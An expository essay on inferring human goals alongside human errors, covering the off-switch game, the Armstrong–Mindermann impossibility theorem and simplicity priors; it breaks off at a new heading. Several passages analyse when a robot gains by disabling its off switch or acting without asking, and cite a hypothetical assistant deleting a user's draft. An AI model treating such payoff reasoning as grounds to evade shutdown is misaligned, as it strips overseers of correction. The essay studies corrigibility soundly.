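# Inferring human goals and human error together, and what this means for an AI's willingness to be switched off

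## The off-switch game and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what she does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. But people rarely behave optimally. They misjudge, forget and give in to temptation, so a machine that learns by watching them has to estimate both their goals and their errors. This matters for AI safety because an AI that is unsure what people want, and treats their decisions as evidence about it, can have a reason to let them switch it off. The strength of that reason depends on how well the AI thinks people choose.

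Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a model of route choice in Google Maps as the method's largest published application. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The main attraction of inferring goals is that a program with an estimate of what drivers want can plan for a road none of them took, instead of only repeating what they did.

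### Goals, behaviour and the step between them

A *reward function* describes what a person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* describes what she does in each situation, with probabilities where her behaviour varies. In principle, anyone can observe her policy, but not her reward function.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Almost everyone would say that she planned badly, not that she wanted to miss it, and psychological research supports that answer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish a variety of academic and non-academic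 tasks, although they did not underestimate how long others would take. But the answer depends on knowledge of people in general, because the record of the student's month does not show which explanation is right.

On the charitable reading, the fault was in the student's *planner*, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat as a mathematical function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all her biases and errors. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a *decomposition* of that policy. One decomposition of the student's month is that she wanted to submit and underestimated the work. Another is that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake and gives too much weight to the pleasure of the moment. Shah and colleagues illustrate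 why the difference matters by imagining an AI assistant that settles on the second decomposition and deletes her draft so that she can have the joy of writing it again.

Most methods avoid the ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. Rawat and Rust's survey covers two literatures, in economics and machine learning, that both assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, with random shocks that make their choices look probabilistic from outside. The usual version in machine learning is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality: a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value/β), so she chooses better options more often. The noise level β sets how random she is. If one of two options is better by one unit, a person with β = 0.5 picks it about 88 per cent of the time, a person with β = 1 about 73 per cent, and a person with β = 10 only about 52 per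 cent. At β = 0 she never errs. The direction of the scale varies between papers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), β stands for rationality, so a high value means a reliable person, and it has to be inverted before the numbers are compared. The same paper describes noisy rationality as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs.

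The student misjudged the time in the way people usually do, so her error has a direction, which noise of this sort lacks. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the harder case of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that can explain departures from the best choice only as random slips will conclude that she wants to smoke, because random slips are unlikely to happen every day. It may still predict her next cigarette very accurately.

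### The moves and the payoffs

A machine with a fixed goal has a general reason to keep running. A robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee cannot fetch it while it is off, so it has this reason even without an instinct for self-preservation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists several remedies that researchers have suggested. A designer could make the AI indifferent between running and stopping, keep it from learning that people can stop it, or make it prefer to stop. The off-switch game formalises a fourth suggestion, which is to leave the AI uncertain about the goal while it believes that people know it.

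*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the situation to one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot aims to maximize the person's utility, which is how much the outcome is worth to her. The robot does not know this utility because she cannot write it down correctly. She knows the value of the action to her, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

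The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass her, for example by disabling the off switch, and act. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to either switch it off or let it proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of the robot being off at zero, so the action is better for her than no action if U is positive and worse if U is negative.

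| Robot's move | If she would switch it off | If she would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision affects the outcome only in the top row. Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot has no interest that conflicts with hers. Any reluctance to wait must therefore come from the robot's beliefs about the action or about her.

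To measure the reluctance, let π(U) be the chance that she lets the action proceed when its value to her is U. The *deference incentive* is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The left-hand term is what the robot expects from waiting: in each case the action's value counts only to the extent that she allows it. The right-hand term is the best the robot can expect without her, which is E[U] if it acts and zero if it switches itself off. When Δ is positive the robot does better by waiting. When Δ is negative it does better by going over her head, either by acting or by shutting down before she has had a say.

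If the action looks good on average, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, and Δ simplifies to E[−U(1 − π(U))]. This is the expected harm her vetoes prevent minus the expected benefit they block. If the action looks bad on average, the alternative is to stay off, and Δ becomes E[U·π(U)], the expected benefit of the useful actions she allows minus the expected harm of the harmful ones she allows.

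The off-switch game is a type of *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share a utility function that only the person knows, and the robot has to learn it by interacting with her. Assistance games now extend well beyond one action and one switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an assistant that works in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, although the paper's own model does not try to learn the person's reward function. The one-action version still shows the incentive clearly, because everything in it fits on one line.

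### Why the robot waits for a rational person

In this game, a rational person lets the action proceed when U is zero or more, so π(U) is 1, and switches the robot off when U is negative, so π(U) is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for such a person Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes about U.

The result can be proved case by case. If U is positive, she says yes, and the robot gets what it would have got by acting. If U is negative, she says no, and the robot gets zero, as it would have by switching itself off. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the better of the two outcomes in every case. Without her, it has to choose between acting and switching itself off before it knows U. The average of the better outcomes cannot be lower than the better of the two averages, so waiting never does worse.

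Deferring to the human does strictly better than acting or staying off if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Acting is a mistake if U is negative and staying off is a mistake if U is positive, and the human corrects whichever mistake comes up.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. Acting without asking yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a perfectly reliable person yields +1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of 0.8. The gain from waiting is therefore Δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, all of which comes from the one case in five where the person stops the robot from doing harm.

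The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the chance of +1 rises to 0.99, acting yields 0.98 and waiting yields 0.99, so Δ falls to 0.01. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's that shows the same pattern with a range of values. An assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because there is a 0.6 probability that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If the range instead runs from −10 to +90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

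Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that, with normally distributed beliefs, the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, grows as its uncertainty widens and falls as the average value of the action moves away from zero in either direction. In a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy hint of the person's preference, it does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthens the incentive to wait but lowers the value of what the robot achieves, so designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible.

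A robot at the other end of the scale is certain of U, so it has nothing to learn from the person. If she is perfectly rational, she will do what the robot would have done, so waiting for her is exactly as good as the robot's best move and Δ is zero. If she has any chance of choosing wrongly, waiting is worse and Δ is negative. A conventional machine with a fixed objective is in this position, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize uncertainty so heavily.

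They also compare their theorem to a well-known one about information, which Neth traces to I. J. Good's work of 1967: an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by taking in free information before it decides. Neth is right that the comparison is looser than it looks. In Good's setting the agent gets the information and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that waits lets Alice choose and cannot book the hotel if she refuses. This difference doesn't matter if Alice is perfectly rational, since a robot that heard her refuse would no longer want to book. It matters if she is fallible, because obeying her may then lower the robot's expected utility, even though listening to her would not.

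### Lightning on the switch

The robot can gain by waiting for a person's decision only if that decision depends on U. Suppose instead that lightning decides whether the robot keeps running, and that the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p regardless of U. Waiting is then worth p × E[U]. If E[U] is positive, this is less than the E[U] the robot gets by acting, unless p = 1. If E[U] is negative, waiting is worth less than the zero the robot gets by staying off, unless p = 0. If E[U] is zero, all three options are worth the same. Waiting for lightning therefore never beats the robot's best alternative, however uncertain the robot is about U.

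So uncertainty produces deference only if the person's choice is linked to her interests, and the two-outcome example shows how much that link is worth. The reliable person lets the action proceed 80 per cent of the time. Suppose lightning also spares the robot 80 per cent of the time. Waiting for the person yields 0.8, while waiting for the lightning yields 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is worse than the 0.6 from acting. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but different actions get through. The gap of 0.32 is the statistical covariance between her choice and U, the degree to which "yes" and "good for her" go together. Random stopping one time in five loses 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because the action is good on average. Subtracting that loss from the 0.32 her judgement contributes leaves 0.20, the same Δ as before.

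The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption but keeps her perfectly rational, and the guarantee fails. In its example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new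 code, the average is 1.75. Always asking does worse here because she cannot see what the assistant sees, even though neither of them is irrational or has the wrong goal. Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows nothing relevant beyond what she knows loses nothing by always asking.

The original game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this. It assumes that her answer reflects what she wants, but Neth points out that people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves and sometimes for strategic reasons. Finally, it assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot that could learn about U elsewhere might disable the switch, gather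 that information, and then decide for itself.

These are fair simplifications for a model of one decision, and a designer could relax several of them by giving people more information or making questions easier to ask. The link between choice and interest is harder to deal with because it is part of the definition of Δ. The function π takes what the action is worth to her and returns what she does about it, so it is a very small planner. The theorem holds because somebody has written the perfect planner into the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later replace it with a noisily rational one, under which Δ can turn negative, but the robot still starts the game knowing β. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, warns that the robot may lose its incentive to obey if the programmers make a mistake in what they build in. For Wängberg and colleagues, the decision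 to defer depends on how confident the robot is in its own judgement and in hers, and the robot needs some basis for its confidence in hers.

The robot cannot learn how her choices relate to her interests just by watching her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives as one principle of assistance games that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. In the two-outcome example, however, the perfect judge and the lightning both approve four in five proposals over a long run. A log of approvals therefore looks the same for both, although Δ is +0.20 for the judge and −0.12 for the lightning. To tell them apart, the robot would have to know which proposals were good for her, which is what it was waiting to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this difficulty is general and that no amount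 of observed behaviour removes it, so the robot's knowledge of the link between her choices and her interests would have to come from something other than her behaviour.

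## Proofs that behaviour does not separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows a person's policy exactly, meaning what she would do in every situation, including those that never come up. The observer also knows her environment, meaning the situations, the actions open to her in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next situation. Such an observer predicts her perfectly and has nothing left to learn from her actions. If it still cannot tell what she wants or how well she chooses, watching her for longer will not help.

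### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann limit rewards to numbers between −1 and 1 and assume that a policy π picks exactly one action per situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a policy can still describe people who learn or change their habits. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's behaviour, and form a decomposition of it, if p(R) = π.

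Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. This works for any π and R, so a woman who eats breakfast every morning may want to eat, want to starve, or care only about the colour of the bowl.

The second half of the theorem is that for any planner that can produce the observed policy, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could not have produced it. For example, a planner that stops the robot in every situation cannot explain a person who sometimes lets it proceed.

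A planner that ignores its input is a strange model of a person, but banning such planners does little to help an observer infer her goals. Suppose there are two situations with two possible responses in each, which makes four policies, and ten candidate reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 planners. For any given reward, a planner fits the person's behaviour if it assigns that reward the policy she actually follows. It can assign any policy to the other nine rewards, so 4^9 = 262,144 planners fit, and the number is the same for every reward. If all planners are equally likely, her behaviour has a probability of one in four whatever she wants, so an observer who sees it should not change its beliefs about her goals. Banning the planners that ignore their input removes exactly one fitting planner per reward, which leaves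 262,143 for each.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in terms of probability. The probability of a behaviour, given a goal, is an average over planners, so an observer cannot calculate it without first assigning a probability to each planner. The observer cannot learn those probabilities from behaviour, because interpreting behaviour requires them.

### Three explanations of the same orders

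Suppose a woman has a household robot that asks before it acts. She lets it wash the dishes, but stops it from throwing away her post and from calling a doctor about her chest pain. Most people would say that she wants clean dishes, her post and her health, and that she made a mistake in stopping the call to the doctor.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions, which fit any behaviour perfectly but explain it trivially. In the first, the *indifferent planner* returns the human's actual policy whatever reward function it is given, and the reward is zero for everything. In the second, the *greedy planner* takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the second one, so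 whatever she does is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0.

| The robot proposes to | Her possible response | Is it what she does? | Value under the indifferent pair | Value under the greedy pair | Value under the reward-minimising pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the dishes | Allow | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wash the dishes | Stop | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw away the post | Allow | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
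| Throw away the post | Stop | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Call a doctor | Allow | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call a doctor | Stop | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In each situation, the greedy planner picks the response worth 1 and the reward-minimising planner picks the response worth −1. The indifferent planner ignores the numbers. All three choose "allow" in the first situation and "stop" in the other two.

None of the three pairs singles out stopping the call to the doctor as a mistake. Under the indifferent pair, she cannot get anything wrong. Under the greedy pair, stopping the call was right because she did it, and more foresight could not improve her choices because she already collects the maximum reward at every step. Under the reward-minimising pair, she loses a full point on every choice, whether it concerns the dishes or the doctor. None of the pairs can describe someone who judges well about letters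 and badly about chest pain, and a robot would need that sort of description to decide when to obey her.

Every sensible decomposition also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits her behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel. The woman's behaviour therefore fits both the ordinary account and one in which she hates clean dishes, letters and good health, and fails to get what she wants whenever she succeeds in the ordinary account.

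### Ambiguities that more evidence can remove

Researchers had long known that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust call this the identification problem and count it among the foundational challenges that economics and machine learning share. The familiar versions of the problem are much milder because they assume that the person chooses well. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort these versions into two kinds.

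*Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of units. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, leaves the best action unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3, and an agent behaves the same with either set. A robot that mistakes one set for the other does no worse. Amin and Singh also count a constant reward as representational ambiguity. If everything is worth the same, every policy is optimal, so no experiment can show that an agent cares about anything. They set this case aside because people who study an agent usually believe that it wants something. The zero reward in the indifferent pair is an example of this known problem, which arises even when the agent is perfectly rational.

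*Experimental* ambiguity arises when behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify an agent's goals. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y and pass through it whenever a shortest route allows. Moving the walls distinguishes the two cases. In one new maze, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

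An experimenter who can build any environment needs surprisingly few of them to infer an agent's goals. Amin and Singh pair off the states, let the agent settle in whichever of each pair it prefers, and repeat with the preferred states until only the best remains. They then find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, they offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds to find the point where the agent switches. All the pairs, and later all the gambles, can run in the same environment at once. With 1,024 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, the procedure takes about thirty environments. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten maze, the best method limited to one environment was off by more than 5 points on at least one square, on a scale that ends at 10.

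At every step, the procedure relies on the inference that the option the agent chose is worth at least as much to it as the alternative. That holds for an optimal agent. If the agent instead always picks the worst option, the procedure, run on the same thirty environments, returns the agent's reward function inverted, with the same accuracy and no sign of an error. Requiring the planner to work the same way in every environment would not help, since always picking the worst option is a consistent rule. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability, which comes from irrationality. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. A new environment only adds rows to the table above, and each pair of planner and reward function fills them in by the rule it already has.

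Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, but two proofs from 2026 find the same problem in models with far less freedom. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probability, and who learns from the results in a standard way. Some users misread results at a fixed rate. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes two in five failures for successes. The option appears to her to succeed 70 per cent of the time, and she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. The two users produce the same sequences of choices with the same probabilities, however long they continue, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is watching. An observer who knew the true success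 rates would be better able to tell them apart, so this result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by forcing an option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option. A user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures more heavily the more she already believes in the option, keeps choosing it, so the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as it wants. The test cannot distinguish an unbiased user from one whose fixed bias consists only of overlooking some successes, because both see the forced failures alike. Even where the test works, the observer is only choosing between models of each type of user that it had from the start, and those models are assumptions about the planner. What a person would do after a run of forced failures is already part of her policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's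 theorem covers it.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Xing assumes that the log odds of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equal a default leaning plus the rater's attention times the difference in value. Attention plays the same role as 1/β in the noise levels used so far. If raters choose A 73 per cent of the time, the log odds are about 1. A could be better by one unit, with attention of 1 and no leaning. B could also be better by two units, with attention of only 0.5 and a leaning of 2 towards A because of its format or position on the screen, since 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. Xing proves that any reward function can fit any set of comparisons, given some set of leanings, so neither more labels nor a larger model can recover the values.

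If the leanings are all zero, however, the only reward functions consistent with the data are those that agree with the majority on every pair compared. The data then determine which answer in each pair has the higher reward, but not by how much. This result also depends on Xing's model never allowing attention to be negative, which excludes raters who see the better answer and choose the worse one. Without these two assumptions, even unlimited data could not determine which answer has the higher reward, but anyone who relies on them needs some reason to think that format and position do not sway real raters.

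### How much a robot can lose

A robot that cannot identify a person's reward function still has to do something. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, set a limit on how well it can protect itself. They studied an agent that sees its reward through a channel that may distort it in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over by treating human behaviour as the distorted signal. The measure is regret, the value lost by following one policy when a better one was available:

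max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

For any policy π the robot follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum regret across all policies and reward functions.

The proof compares a reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function for which the best and worst policies' totals are furthest apart, and let those totals be M and m. If the robot's policy earns V, its regret is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the robot earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. By the first theorem, R and −R both fit everything the robot has observed, so it cannot rule out the one that gives it the larger regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of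 which has any value. A robot that does not know which one can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, and it then loses exactly half of the attainable value, whichever state is the valuable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but the theorem's bound is half the maximum. The bound is also a worst case over all reward functions, including those that nobody would take seriously, so it does not predict what a robot will lose in practice. Suppose the robot in the two-state example had good grounds for being 99 per cent sure that the left-hand state was the valuable one. By staying there it would lose 1 per cent of the attainable value on average, although it would lose everything if it were wrong. The theorem does not make staying a bad policy, but combined with the first theorem, it means that the robot's 99 per cent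 confidence has to come from something besides observed behaviour.

Caution does not get round the bound either. Doing nothing is also a policy, and under some reward functions it is a disastrous one.

### The three-button agent

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple agent. It presses button 0 until somebody outside presses button X, then presses button 1 until somebody presses X again, and keeps switching between the two until it shuts down.

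The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from something like tiresome social obligations. Or it may always be rational, in which case X changes which button it enjoys. Pressing X could therefore harm the agent, help it, or change its tastes, and even an observer who has the complete program cannot tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same difficulty about advertising. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they really like the products.

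In the discussion under the original post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one reader objected that this agent resembles a person even less than a thermostat does. Another asked what the preferences of a retractable pen were, and suggested that the framework did not apply. Armstrong replied that the agent was an example, not a proof, and pointed to chess programs. If a program holds on to its bishops, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and a badly written routine overvalues bishops. This is a better example than the buttons because a chess program searches ahead and picks the moves it scores highest, yet its behaviour still fits either goal.

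The post also opens with the claim that humans have no values, which is more than the argument supports. As a commenter observed, a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it. The theorem shows that behaviour does not determine a person's reward function, but she may still have one.

Looking inside an agent may reveal more about its goals than watching it does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as though he has that hand, but she calls. She may want money and expect to win because of the probabilities. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If her program computes her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she seems to want money. If it computes them from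 Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she seems to want to flatter him. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, so anyone who adds them has to make assumptions again.

### Why such an easy proof matters

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of their first theorem trivial, and Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising. If every kind of distortion is possible, the signal has effectively no connection to the truth. The same objection would apply to most of machine learning, because no method can predict anything if every pattern is equally likely to continue in every way. Prediction works in practice because the world is more regular than that. People also infer one another's wishes fairly well every day, so a theorem that rules this out may seem to omit whatever lets them do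 it.

That is largely right. The theorem proves only that an observer needs some assumption about how people choose, so a weak assumption may still be enough. Shah and colleagues say the result immediately blocks anyone who hopes to learn biases purely from data, but they go on to test assumptions much weaker than perfect rationality, such as that the person's goal is known in some tasks. The work on corrupted rewards suggests that whether an assumption is enough will depend on which one it is. Everitt and colleagues find that even under strong simplifying assumptions, agents that reason carefully about the corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret, while with richer sources of data an agent can sometimes overcome the corruption completely.

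In ordinary prediction, someone who fits the wrong curve to a set of measurements will usually find out, because later measurements miss the curve. Further observations of behaviour will not expose a wrong decomposition, because all the compatible decompositions predict the same behaviour. The greedy pair and the reward-minimising pair would therefore both pass the standard check in machine learning, which is to test a model on data it has not seen.

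So the assumption has to be right from the start, and even plausible ones can be wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a weak assumption, that people learn from experience. If a toddler is offered a cupcake and a cricket fifty times, and she starts by eating the cricket and crying but ends by reliably eating the cupcake and smiling, she presumably prefers the cupcake. This assumption does not require her to be rational at any particular moment, and it would rule out the interpretation that she is minimising her reward. But under it, a smoker's growing habit would also count as evidence that she has learned what she likes, even if she wishes to quit.

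Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort *normative* because they determine what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot do. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. They first examine the usual remedy for problems of this kind, which is to prefer simple explanations.

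## Whether preferring the simplest explanation settles the matter

Anyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10 next, although infinitely many rules continue the series in some other way. Proofs that learning is impossible usually stop applying once the learner favours simple rules over complicated ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this preference does not help with the theorem about planners and rewards, because the degenerate decompositions are among the simplest. Armstrong writes in the first version of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he initially thought it might help.

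### Why the degenerate explanations are short

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program for them is much shorter than the list itself. A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities, typically by halving the weight of an explanation for every extra bit in its shortest program. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If the two are decompositions of the same policy, no later observation changes that ratio.

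Suppose a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behaviour, and the shortest program for the pair is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns this into a program for her policy. The shortest program for her policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the pair.

Each degenerate pair then takes a slightly longer program than the policy alone. The program for the indifferent pair adds a reward of zero and an instruction to return the policy whatever the reward. The program for the greedy pair adds a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action in question matches the policy's action, and 0 otherwise. It also adds the greedy planner, which is only a loop that finds the largest number in a list. The reward-minimising pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added.

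If these additions never exceed 200 bits, each of the three pairs needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The same steps work from any starting pair, including the simplest one that fits her behaviour, so each degenerate pair is within 200 bits of the minimum, however complicated she is.

The two minus signs also work on the decomposition most people would endorse. For the woman with the household robot, the account in which she values her health and the one in which she hates it differ in length by at most a few symbols. The proof does not determine which is shorter. Changing a single word turns a program that looks for the largest number into one that looks for the smallest.

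How much this proves depends on the size of the additions. Two hundred bits is a tiny fraction of a million, but under the halving rule it corresponds to a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. If the endorsed pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were 200 bits longer, a simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour the endorsed pair. A reviewer of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to the NeurIPS conference similarly objected that the group of pairs counted as simplest grew exponentially with the constant, so the result meant little without an upper limit on the constant. The published paper gives no number, and calls a programming language reasonable if the constant is intuitively low.

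The constant is less of a problem for the negated pair, because negation is such a small change. Even if the endorsed pair were five bits simpler, a robot's odds against the exact opposite of the woman's goals would be only 32 to 1. The proof shows that the other degenerate pairs are never much more complex than the endorsed one. To show that they are simpler, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim.

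### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the decomposition people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. They have no formal definition of an endorsed decomposition, and they point out that anyone who had one would probably have already solved the whole problem.

Their first argument is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an example of anchoring bias. A decomposition that treats this effect as an error has to include its exact size for each person and each product. It has to cover, for instance, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In general, it has to contain enough information to work out how far a person falls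 short of her goals in every situation. Under each degenerate pair, this shortfall is the same at every step, so it takes almost no information to describe.

On its own, this argument does not support the conjecture. The person's policy already includes what she would bid after thinking of any set of digits, so her detailed biases make the policy complicated too. The conjecture requires the endorsed pair to contain information missing from the policy. The best candidate is the judgement that it is a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a number, but not because it tastes better.

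Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is that such judgements depend on who makes them. They cite Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A decomposition of someone's behaviour would therefore contain information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever produced it.

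This is better evidence, because none of that information is in the policy of the person being observed. But disagreement can take little information to describe. Picking one of a thousand competing views of rationality takes only about ten bits. If people disagree about thousands of separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another, specifying one person's view takes thousands of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples show that people disagree, but not how many independent choices their disagreements involve.

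Armstrong and Mindermann's third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one. The economic theory of revealed preference is simple, but it assumes that people choose rationally, so it treats a failure to reach an achievable goal as a sign that the person did not want to reach it. They describe the long search as indicative but not a proof.

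The main reason to doubt the conjecture is that the endorsed pair might be the shortest way to write down the policy, which the proof does not rule out. Suppose a man drives home from work and takes a different route whenever a road is closed. Saying that he wants to get home and has a poor sense of direction takes far fewer words than listing every turn he would make in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann write in their introduction that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy. If people in general are like this driver, the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function. The degenerate pairs then consist of that program plus some extra instructions, so a search that starts with the shortest programs will find the endorsed pair first.

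The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour need not come in two parts, with one marked as her goal. It might contain cravings, habits, forecasts and social reflexes, and a robot that had the program would still have to work out which of these to serve and which to correct. If a smoker wants to quit, for example, the program's shortness does not determine whether her craving belongs in the reward function or the planner. Nobody has found a simple procedure that infers a person's biases from her behaviour, but this is weak evidence against relying on simplicity, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

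The NeurIPS reviewer criticized the same weak point. The submitted version relied on the assumption that information about a person's biases is complex even for someone who knows her policy, and the reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified. Armstrong and Mindermann's response later convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

### Why physics does not have the same problem

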